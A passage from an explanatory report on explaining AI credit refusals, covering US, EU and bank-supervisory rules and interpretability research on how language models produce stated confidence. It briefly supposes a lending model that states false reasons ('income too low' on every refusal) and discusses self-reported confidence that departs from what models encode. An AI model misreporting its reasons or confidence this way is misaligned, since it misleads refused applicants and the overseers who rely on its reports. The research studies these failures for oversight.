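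Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three amendments, none of which concerns notices of refusal. One eliminates the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral rule that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if it did not intend to discriminate. Removing the test arguably makes accurate reasons more important. If the model refused our applicant because of her address, which may reflect the racial make-up of the neighbourhood, but the notice cites her income, she does not learn the fact that might have led her to question the decision.

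### The European right to an explanation

European data protection law imposes a similar requirement. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

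The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had used an automated assessment and found CK not creditworthy enough. CK asked how the assessment worked, and the agency invoked trade secrets. The Austrian data protection authority and then a federal court sided with CK, but the city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because they thought the agency had already disclosed enough. CK challenged that refusal in Vienna's administrative court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

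The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court handling the case, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's right.

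A statement like "82% confident" also fails here, because it is an output of the process and doesn't explain how the process used the applicant's data. The route display that Sethi's group proposes would probably fail too, since it doesn't show how the system used her income and debts.

Explaining how a change in the data would alter the result looks more promising for complex models, since a lender can check the explanation by rerunning the model with different data. But this gives slightly different information from the US notice. In the scorecard example, the European applicant could learn that a certain increase in income would have led to approval. A US notice with the same content would leave out the debts. Conversely, a notice that lists "existing debts" without saying how or why they counted may satisfy Regulation B but probably gives too little detail for the Court of Justice.

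The GDPR right is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender might hope to avoid it by having an employee sign each refusal. The Court of Justice had already made that harder in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it.

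### The AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness, but not systems that detect financial fraud. Three of the Act's articles are relevant to self-reports, and their requirements differ.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for its deployers, here the banks that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that explains its output. A well-calibrated confidence score could help a loan officer, but the instructions would have to state how the provider established the calibration and on which applicants.

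Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. These overseers must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An overseer can use a model's confidence score to identify cases that deserve attention. The score alone gives her little basis for overriding a particular refusal, because she can't check a percentage against the documents in the file.

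Article 86 gives a person the right to ask the deployer of a high-risk AI system for an explanation if a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them and, in their view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and it must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The system's confidence in its output might be part of describing its role, but explaining the main elements requires reasons. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so the GDPR may come first for fully automated refusals. Article 86 could matter more where a loan officer makes the final decision with the system's help.

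The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. Duties for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, lenders do not yet have to comply with Articles 13 and 14. It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet, because it is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the Act's high-risk classification. For now, the GDPR gives a refused applicant a firmer basis for demanding an explanation.

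### What bank supervisors want from validation

Bank supervisors focus instead on the risk that a bank will lose money or make poor decisions because a model is wrong or because staff misuse it. For 15 years, their reference point in the US was SR 11-7, a 2011 document that called for banks to validate models by examining their conceptual soundness, monitoring them in use and comparing their outputs with real outcomes. It also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed.

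On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the same three parts of validation, but presents them as principles that each bank can adapt to its size and risks. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

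To assess conceptual soundness, a validator examines the model's design, assumptions and underlying data. The guidance mentions measures of interpretability, or comparison with other models, as alternatives for models where theoretical analysis is impractical. A bank that buys its model from a vendor may not get the code or the data, but it should still understand the model's design and performance. A language model's account of its own reasoning would be a poor substitute for this missing information unless someone had tested the account, since effective challenge requires a reviewer who is independent of the model.

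A model's confidence estimates are most useful in outcomes analysis. The bank can test whether its repayment estimates are well calibrated by comparing them with the share of approved applicants who later repay. The bank repeats this test during monitoring, because a model that was well calibrated when jobs were plentiful may be poorly calibrated in a recession.

Refusals are much harder to check, because the bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. It can't assume that refused applicants behave like approved ones with similar files, because whatever led it to refuse them may also affect repayment. The bank could lend to a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, which costs money, or track how refused applicants repay other lenders, which gives incomplete data. Without such evidence, the "82% confident" attached to our applicant's refusal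 is an extrapolation from people the bank accepted.

Even perfect outcome data would not show that a stated reason is false. A bank could validate the predictions of a model that writes "income too low" on every refusal, whatever the real reason, and still send out thousands of unlawful notices.

The 2026 guidance explicitly excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can take actions with some autonomy. It calls them "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls through their own governance. So if a bank uses a statistical model to make the decision and a language model to draft the letter, the guidance covers only the statistical model. Separating the two also lets staff compare the letter with the statistical model's factors before sending it.

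The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced plans in April for a request for information on banks' use of AI (*Model Risk Management*, 2026). On 4 November 2026, it issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate generative and agentic systems, including those that make credit decisions. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order from October. According to the OCC (2026), the strength of controls could depend on the consequences of a failure rather than on technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may therefore present more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

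The framework's illustrative method for grading model risk includes an explainability score, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The score reflects whether someone can trace an output to a rationale that satisfies legal duties such as notifying refused applicants of the reasons. The OCC's examples place real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second.

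Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) emphasizes that the framework creates no new requirements and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework does give examiners questions to consider, including whether the people who oversee a system have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Another is whether validating a system once is enough when its outputs vary from run to run, or when a vendor can change the model. This second question applies to stated reasons as much as to decisions, since an update could change the explanations for credit refusals without changing the refusals.

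### Models whose reasons are visible

A lender could avoid much of this difficulty by using a model simple enough for people to see from its structure how it reaches decisions. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for people to understand or if its owner keeps it secret.

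Her main argument concerns explanations produced after the fact, often by fitting a simpler model to the black box's decisions. Such an explanation can't match the black box everywhere, because then the black box would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the person affected can't tell which group their case is in. Even when the two agree on a decision, they may have used different factors to reach it, which would make a notice based on the explanation false under Regulation B.

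Rudin illustrates the danger with COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had analyzed COMPAS scores with a simpler statistical model and concluded that they depended on race, even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objected that the simpler model might have misrepresented how COMPAS uses age, which could make race appear to matter even if the system did not depend on it. She argued that nobody outside the company could determine whether it did, because the formula was secret, but she did not claim that COMPAS was fair.

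She also disputes the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. She reports that well-designed simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on data organized into meaningful columns, such as income or number of previous arrests. A short list of rules based on age and criminal history predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. In 2018, her group entered a competition run by the credit scoring company FICO, which asked teams to build a black box for home loan data and then explain it. The group submitted an interpretable model instead and found it about as accurate as the black boxes they had tried. Rudin suggests that organizations should not deploy a black box for high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker alternative would require them to report how accurate an interpretable model would be.

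One problem with this argument is that simple types of model aren't always easy to understand. Lipton had already argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that a linear model with many heavily processed inputs may be no more intelligible than a neural network. User experiments in *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) give this doubt some support. They tested how well people could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important factor in two public policy settings. Participants sometimes did as well with black boxes that came with explanations as with interpretable models. Bell and colleagues suggest that extra information about a model may have confused participants.

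Understanding a model does not necessarily lead to better decisions either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who could see the workings of a model with only two inputs were better at predicting what it would do, but no better at following its advice when that would have helped. Seeing a model's workings also made people worse at noticing its large mistakes.

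These findings weaken the claim that interpretable models help the people who use them, but they matter less for a notice of refusal. Regulation B requires the reasons to be accurate, and a compliance officer can check a scorecard's reasons by subtracting one column from another, without relying on an applicant's intuition or the model's description of itself. The reasons may still be unhelpful or unfair, since a scorecard can give too much weight to length of residence, but the weights are visible, so the bank can't plausibly claim that it didn't know about them.

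The stronger reply to Rudin is that her claim about accuracy applies mainly to data with meaningful columns, like a traditional loan application. Lenders that use language models often want them to read free text, such as a business plan or an applicant's written explanation of a missed payment, and there is no obvious scorecard for that. A lender could have a language model extract a few facts, let staff correct them and then pass them to a scorecard, but this discards anything else the model could have drawn from the text. If that extra information would substantially improve decisions, the lender has to choose between accuracy and reasons it can verify. Under Rudin's weaker proposal, the lender would at least have to measure the difference in accuracy before choosing the black box.

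## How a language model produces a stated confidence

A lender that uses a language model to read applications can have it write "82% confident" after each decision. The number could be a phrase the model has learned to put after decisions, or it could come from an internal signal of how good the answer is. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for such a signal in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) by changing the internal state of open models and observing how their stated confidence changed. Their experiments are the strongest evidence so far that stated confidence has an internal basis.

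### Two hypotheses

Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers, and short factual questions, such as the name for a hare's nest (a form). The model first answered each question. A second prompt then showed it the question, its answer and a line break, followed by instructions to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and the model continued with a level.

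Under the "just-in-time" hypothesis, the model works out its confidence only at that final colon, by looking back at the question and the answer. Under the "cached retrieval" hypothesis, the model evaluates its answer as soon as it completes it, stores the result, and retrieves that result when it has to state a confidence level.

The two hypotheses make different predictions because of how language models process text. Each layer updates the activations for every token and can use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens, but not later ones. The activations at the line break after the answer therefore can't depend on the later request for a confidence level. If they carry a signal that controls the stated confidence, the model evaluated its answer before it reached the request.

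This design has a small weakness because the prompt opens by telling the model that it will see an answer it gave earlier, which may be enough to trigger some evaluation. The experiments can show that Gemma evaluates an answer before it reaches the request for a confidence level, but they can't quite show that it does so every time it answers a question.

### Changing the activations

In activation steering, researchers add a chosen direction to a model's activations and check whether the output changes accordingly. Kumaran and colleagues averaged Gemma's activations over 25 questions on which it had stated very high confidence and over 25 on which it had stated very low confidence, then took the difference between the two averages. Gemma had answered all 50 questions correctly, so the difference should reflect confidence rather than correctness. They then added or subtracted this difference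 in the activations for new questions, at one token and one layer at a time.

At the line break, adding the difference raised stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, steering worked best at layers 30 to 35. A model works through its layers in order, so one would expect this pattern if it stored the signal at the line break and later moved it to the colon. Steering had no effect at the token right after the line break or at the colon just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first word.

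A push of this kind might change the stated confidence without resembling anything the model normally does. Activation patching avoids this problem by using the model's own activations. The researchers replaced the tokens of the answer with an average from 100 other trials, so that Gemma no longer had a real answer to evaluate. On 200 questions where it had been highly confident, its stated confidence fell to the lowest level. They then restored the original activations at a single token in a single layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. For example, if confidence had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05, a 24.3% recovery would raise it to about 0.27. Restoring the final colon in the late layers recovered nearly all of the lost confidence, but this result is less informative because the model converts those activations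 directly into its next word.

Patching tests whether the activations at one position are enough to restore the reported confidence, and noising tests whether they are necessary. For the noising test, the researchers replaced the activations at the line break with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials, which removes whatever was specific to the question. This partly disrupted the stated confidence, again most strongly at layer 25. Other layers may carry the same information, or the model may have other ways of producing a confidence level.

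The activations at the line break might still encode some feature of the answer's content, such as its topic, that only correlates with confidence. To rule this out, the researchers moved these activations from one question to another. Gemma's stated confidence fell when a high-confidence question received activations from a low-confidence one, and rose with the opposite swap. The effect peaked at layer 26 and exceeded the disruption from swaps between questions with similar confidence. The text of the question and answer stayed the same, so Gemma's stated confidence partly reflected its confidence in a different answer.

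### The route from answer to report

Kumaran and colleagues traced how the signal travels by blocking attention between particular tokens, so that one could no longer use information from the other. When they blocked the final colon's attention to the question and the answer, the stated confidence level changed in about 10% of cases, no more than when they blocked the token after the line break as a control. The colon therefore doesn't seem to evaluate the answer from scratch.

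If the colon retrieves a stored result instead, blocking its access to the line break should have had a larger effect, but it had none with the ten-level prompt. The researchers suspected that the signal was reaching the colon indirectly, through the more than one hundred tokens of instructions between the line break and the colon. They wrote a much shorter prompt that asked only for a digit from 0 to 9. With this prompt, blocking the colon's access to the line break changed the digit in up to about 21% of cases, with the largest effect at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's access to the answer changed it in about 20%, at layers 22 to 28.

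So the signal runs from the answer to the line break and from there to the colon, but this can't be the only route. With the ten-level prompt, the stated level changed in 70% of cases when the researchers prevented every later token from drawing on the answer, and in 40% when they let only the line break draw on it. The line break evidently passes on much of the necessary information, but the tokens of the instructions seem to use the answer too. Since those tokens come after the request has begun, some of the evaluation may happen on request, spread across the instructions. Kumaran and colleagues consider stored confidence the dominant mechanism in the settings they studied, but not the only one.

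### What the stored signal contains

A model could most simply base its stated confidence on the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer. To test this, the researchers tried to predict Gemma's stated confidence on 3,000 questions from six summaries of those probabilities, including their mean, their minimum and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, the six summaries explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the activations at the line break explained up to another 38% of the variance.

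Kumaran and colleagues infer that the model evaluates how well its answer fits the question, rather than just reporting how readily it produced the words. There is good evidence that the stated confidence is not a simple readout of token probabilities, especially because steering, patching and noising at the point where Gemma chose its answer all left that confidence unchanged. It is less clear what the signal beyond those probabilities represents. It may include the quality of the answer, but it could also include anything else that influences the report, such as how familiar a name is.

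A richer signal can still be less accurate. Gemma answered 77.4% of 7,858 trivia questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. The mean token probability, which contributes little to the stated confidence, had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.75. Gemma's stated confidence was also only moderately stable. Its ratings when the confidence instructions came before the question had a correlation of 0.63 with its ratings for the same questions when the instructions came after the answer.

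### Other models and the limits of the evidence

The main pattern held when Gemma stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and when it worked on mathematics problems or the MMLU exam. On MMLU, where Gemma mostly stated high confidence, the swaps worked mainly in one direction, raising low confidence. Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, gave similar results, though steering had less effect. Its stated confidence was better calibrated than Gemma's (ECE 0.06) but separated right answers from wrong ones less well (AUROC 0.65).

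Mistral's Magistral Small 24B is closer to the systems a bank might now use, because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. As before, restoring the line break recovered a substantial part of the lost confidence, and swaps shifted the report, but noising the line break had no effect. Information about confidence built up over the written reasoning, and the last token of that reasoning held about as much as the line break did, so the model could probably retrieve it from there instead. Magistral also chose "Almost certain" for about 92% of the questions, so its reports are of limited use however the model produces them.

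These results come from open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, because the methods require access to activations. The answers were typically a few tokens long, and only Magistral wrote out its reasoning. A model deciding on a long application file might spread its evaluation over many more tokens. The researchers did not test small changes in the wording of the prompt, or whether telling a model to sound confident changes the stored signal or only how the model expresses it. They disclose that their employer develops Gemma, the model used for most of the evidence.

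### Whether the signal also governs behaviour

A model's internal confidence would be more useful for referral if the model also acted on it by declining to answer or asking for help. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In the first round, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to choose an answer and got 63.7% right. When given a fifth option that let it abstain, it declined 56.6% of the questions but got only 69.1% of the rest right. Its token probabilities from the first round were a much better predictor of which questions it would decline than the difficulty of the questions was.

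The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B along a direction that separated confident trials from doubtful ones. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest steering towards doubt raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% when steered towards doubt and 53.7% when steered towards confidence, since steering towards confidence made the model more willing to answer without giving it more knowledge.

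This is good evidence that an internal signal drives abstention, but that signal may not be the one that produces stated confidence. To find their direction, the researchers ranked trials by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the direction may partly represent the tendency to abstain. They also took the direction from the last token before the answer, and in the experiments on stored confidence, steering Gemma at the corresponding token did not change its stated confidence.

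*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* tests more directly for a shared signal. The study found directions in a larger open model from Meta that tracked uncertainty in its token probabilities as it answered multiple-choice questions. The same directions carried over to other datasets, to stated confidence, and to delegation, where the model can hand over a question instead of answering it. Steering the model along these directions changed how often it delegated. Removing them had a weaker and more selective effect, which suggests that they can influence delegation but the model doesn't depend on them alone. This is compatible with token probabilities explaining only 10% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence, because two signals can share a component and still differ in most other respects.

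A hospital or bank would also need to know whether a model follows the referral threshold in its instructions. In the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues told four models to abstain when their confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. They compared the models' choices with a measure of confidence based on token probabilities, rescaled to match accuracy. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80% by this measure, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. DeepSeek's model came much closer, abstaining half the time at about 76%. Gemma barely responded to the original instruction until the threshold reached 80%, and the researchers wrote 20 paraphrases to find one that worked. A hospital that put "refer any case below 80%" in a prompt would therefore have to measure which threshold the model actually applied.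 It could instead have ordinary software compare a validated confidence score with the threshold.

### Why an internal source is not enough

The experiments on Gemma support a limited kind of faithfulness, because the stated confidence derives at least partly from an evaluation inside the model. But a faithful report can still mislead. In the swap experiment, the stated confidence still followed the internal signal, but that signal no longer matched the answer.

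In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) argues that a model's evaluation of its answer isn't mainly an estimate of correctness. Models answered a question and stated their confidence. In a later prompt, they saw their answer again and decided whether to give it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". Across two datasets and four models that did not write out reasoning, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with a median AUROC difference of 0.13 when the models chose among ten levels of confidence. For token probabilities, the median difference was only about 0.02.

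A gap like this could have a trivial explanation. If a model simply withheld every answer below a certain confidence, its confidence would predict the decision to answer or abstain almost perfectly, even if it was meant as an estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with token probabilities, which were the better guide to correctness. The remainder still predicted the decision but was almost useless for predicting whether the answer was right. In two Gemma models, the activations just after the answer also contained information about the later decision, before the models had seen the option to abstain. If stated confidence does mainly reflect that decision, "Almost certain" means that the model would stand by its answer, and a doctor who reads it as a 90% chance of being right is inferring more than the signal supports.

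Knowing how a model produces its stated confidence does not explain why it made a decision. The researchers traced Gemma's confidence back only as far as the finished answer, but an applicant's debts or address would influence a lending model before it reached an answer. The signal they steered also varies only from less to more confident, so a model could report the same 82% confidence for refusals with quite different causes.

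## When stated confidence departs from what the model encodes

Confidence estimates derived from a model's activations can be better calibrated than the confidence the model states. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events. The model reads a question and some retrieved articles, reasons in writing, and gives a short answer and the probability that it is right. The test covered 3,020 forecasts on 302 questions whose outcomes were known.

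The model's forecasts were right 70% of the time when its stated confidence was 93%, and 44% of the time when it was 75%. Stated confidence below 50% was nearly calibrated. Overall, stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe. But both had an AUROC of about 0.76, so the probe was no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones.

To train the probe, the researchers recorded the model's activations on other questions and labelled each forecast right or wrong, using a second language model to match answers to outcomes. They tried all 36 layers, several positions in the written reasoning, and three ways of combining the activations of many tokens: averaging them, giving some tokens more weight than others, and recording which activations rise and fall together across the text. Probes that weighted tokens ranked forecasts well but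 were overconfident. Probes that recorded which activations move together ranked them about as well and were better calibrated, so the researchers chose one of these, at layer 21.

On unfamiliar news sources, the probe was still better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, but its own calibration got worse. Its ECE on Sky Sports questions was 0.064, against 0.089 for stated confidence. On Al Jazeera questions, the figures were 0.140 and 0.178, so the probe was less well calibrated there than stated confidence had been on the original test. A bank that validated such a probe on one kind of loan would have to validate it again before using it on another.

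### Whether the probe knows more

The equal AUROCs suggest a simpler explanation than hidden knowledge, which is that the researchers fitted the probe to labelled outcomes but did not adjust the model's stated confidence. With the same labels, a table could replace 93% with 70% and 75% with 44%. This is called recalibration. Isotonic regression, a common form, fits the corrected values to the outcomes without reversing the order of any two statements. Recalibration needs no access to activations, so a bank that rents a model can do it.

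Sarfati and colleagues made this fairer comparison on competition mathematics, using a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. The recalibrated confidence statements had an expected calibration error of 0.125, compared with 0.143 for the probe (lower is better). The probe was still better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative, which used token probabilities.

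The evidence of unreported information is better for GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model from Zhipu AI. On forecasting questions, a probe had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for the model's stated confidence. Recalibration can't close this gap because it doesn't improve the ranking that AUROC measures. The probe kept a clear advantage after the researchers excluded runs in which the model had already written a probability in its reasoning. In the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, a similar advantage was no longer statistically clear after a comparable check.

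A probe could do well partly by detecting whether the supplied articles contained the answer, and may not be detecting anything like doubt. Eternis-Forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contained the answer, but only 26% to 33% of the time when they did not. Such a probe would still be useful for referral, though its output would reflect the documents more than the model's assessment of itself.

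### Accuracy and confidence as directions

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied how stated confidence relates to what a model encodes internally, using three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used separate prompts to have a model solve a problem, rate its chance of solving the problem without attempting it, or give the rating and then the solution. They measured accuracy on each question as the share of 50 attempts that were right.

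They then trained two linear probes, each of which multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the best probes explained 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence, but their weights had almost nothing in common.

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. If a model had only two activations, *x* and *y*, and the accuracy probe used only *x* while the confidence probe used only *y*, the two directions would be orthogonal (at right angles). Raising *y* would then raise the confidence reading and leave the accuracy reading unchanged. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen, the cosine similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

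This result means only that the two probes overlap about as little as chance would produce, because nearly all pairs of randomly chosen directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to orthogonal. Miao and Ungar confirmed this with groups of ten directions for each signal. The average angle between the groups was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with 79 for random groups.

The readings can also be related even when their weights are orthogonal. In the two-activation model, stated confidence would still track accuracy if easy questions raised both *x* and *y*. The measured similarity between the two directions also depends on how they are found. When the researchers subtracted average activations on low-confidence questions from those on high-confidence ones, and did the same for accuracy, the similarity reached +0.26 at layer 21 for the prompt that only asked for a rating.

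The similarity fell as low as −0.63, at layer 15, when the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. Activations typical of high confidence then resembled those typical of low accuracy. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a hard problem inflates confidence. But this prompt asked for the rating first, and they used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The written reasoning therefore can't have caused the change, though the instruction to solve the problem may have. Whatever the cause, a bank should compare a combined request with two separate ones before choosing between them.

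Their correction starts with a probe that reads the model's activations before it answers and estimates its chance of being right. The researchers then steer the activations while the model states its confidence, choosing the steering strength that should make it state the probe's estimate. The table compares the resulting ECE on mathematics problems with that of SteerConf, an earlier method that combines ratings from cautiously and confidently worded prompts.

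| Model | Stated confidence | SteerConf | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 |

These gains are large, but the comparison omits the simplest alternative, which is to recalibrate the original statements with the same labelled data. Steering also makes the model repeat a probe's estimate in place of its original statement, and a bank with access to the activations could display that estimate directly.

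### Confidence as commitment

Kumaran argues that stated confidence follows the model's readiness to stand by its answer more closely than it follows accuracy. He measures this as the gap between two AUROCs, one for predicting the model's later decision to give or withhold the answer and one for predicting correctness.

His main evidence comes from the part of the rating that token probabilities can't account for. In the models that did not write out reasoning, this remainder predicted the decision with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. When he instead subtracted the rating from the token probabilities, the remainder predicted both the decision (0.63) and correctness (0.69).

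The gap also appears in larger models that reason in writing. Kumaran tested Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and the thinking mode of Qwen 3 235B on four sets of questions, some at expert level. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. Token probabilities predict correctness less well in these models, so the subtraction test is weaker for them.

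In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53. The directions for decision and correctness were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity −0.01). The model withheld more answers when it was steered towards low confidence along the part of the confidence direction that did not overlap with token probability.

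The study's design may exaggerate the gap. For both the rating and the decision, the researcher showed the model its earlier answer and asked it to judge that answer, whereas the token probabilities came from the original answering step. Some of what the rating and the decision have in common may therefore come from how the model reacts to being asked to judge its own answer. Kumaran also accepts that stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

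If he is right, an auditor could easily validate the wrong thing. Suppose a lending model states 90% confidence on 70 applications and 50% on another 30. It stands by the first 70 decisions and withdraws the other 30, but it is right on 80% of each group. Stated confidence predicts the withdrawals perfectly (AUROC 1) but predicts correctness no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). An auditor who checked that the model withdrew its low-confidence decisions would find no fault. Yet referring those 30 cases would leave 14 errors in the other 70, the same 20% error rate as before, and the auditor would discover this only by comparing the decisions with real outcomes.

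A bank that refers low-confidence decisions for review and separately lets the model decline difficult cases might also overestimate its protection. Both controls may depend on the same internal state, in which case two offer little more protection than one. A wrong decision in which the model has high confidence could pass both.

### Whether the findings conflict

These results seem to conflict with those of Kumaran and colleagues, who found that Gemma evaluates its answer and stores the result for a later report, but differences in what the researchers asked and when explain much of the conflict. Gemma rated an answer it had already finished. The models that Miao and Ungar tested gave a rating before solving the problem, or without solving it at all, so they were predicting their own performance rather than evaluating a finished answer.

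Differences between models explain less. Both studies tested Qwen 2.5 7B, though perhaps not the same variant, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.06 in one and 0.36 in the other. The task and the wording of the request probably account for much of that difference.

The fact that a model stores a signal also doesn't show whether the signal is accurate. Kumaran found his commitment signal in Gemma 4 at the position that corresponds to the line break where Gemma 3 stored its evaluation, so the two studies may describe the same signal. The earlier paper inferred that Gemma judges how well the answer fits the question, while the later one inferred that the signal mostly reflects readiness to commit. The later interpretation has more direct support because only that study compared the signal with a subsequent decision.

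Researchers still disagree about what it means for a model to know that it is wrong. Miao and Ungar describe overconfidence as a failure to read out knowledge the model has. However, a successful probe shows only that someone with labelled examples can extract information about correctness, not that the model uses it. In Gemma 3, Kumaran and colleagues could read correctness from activations at positions where steering had no effect on stated confidence. Stated confidence may therefore faithfully reflect the signal that produced it while omitting information that a probe can find.

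### Newer models and the wording of the question

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found much better results in two recent commercial models. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash each answered 100 trivia questions and stated their confidence with each answer. After one question with a disputed answer was excluded, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.937 for Sonnet and 0.956 for DeepSeek, and an ECE below 0.05 for both. These AUROCs are imprecise because Sonnet made only eight errors and DeepSeek nine. The questions were also fairly easy for these models, whereas the models Kumaran tested without written reasoning answered only 29% to 65% of his questions correctly.

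Even these models' stated confidence was sensitive to wording. The researchers showed each model its answers again and asked for the probability that each answer was right. They then reworded the request, or asked for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracted it from 1. Confidence in the same answers moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, depending on the model and the wording. If the same held for a lender using that threshold on 1,000 applications, rewording one line of the prompt would change who decides 40 to 90 of them.

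A lender could ask the model for its confidence in several ways and refer for review any case where the answers fall on both sides of the threshold. This would catch unstable ratings but miss errors the model is consistently confident about.

The answer key needs checking as well. Automatic scoring marked seven correct answers as wrong. In one case, a model wrote "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell". A confident correct answer with a wrong label looks like overconfidence, so a validator who doesn't check the labels may recalibrate a model that was already well calibrated.

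### Training a model to report its uncertainty

One way to improve stated confidence is to train the model on examples of how confident it should have been. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tested this on Gemma 3 4B in a preregistered study, with the hypotheses and decision rules published before data collection. The study sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set a target confidence for each question based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching the model false answers, the study kept only the 1,107 questions on which the most common answer was right.

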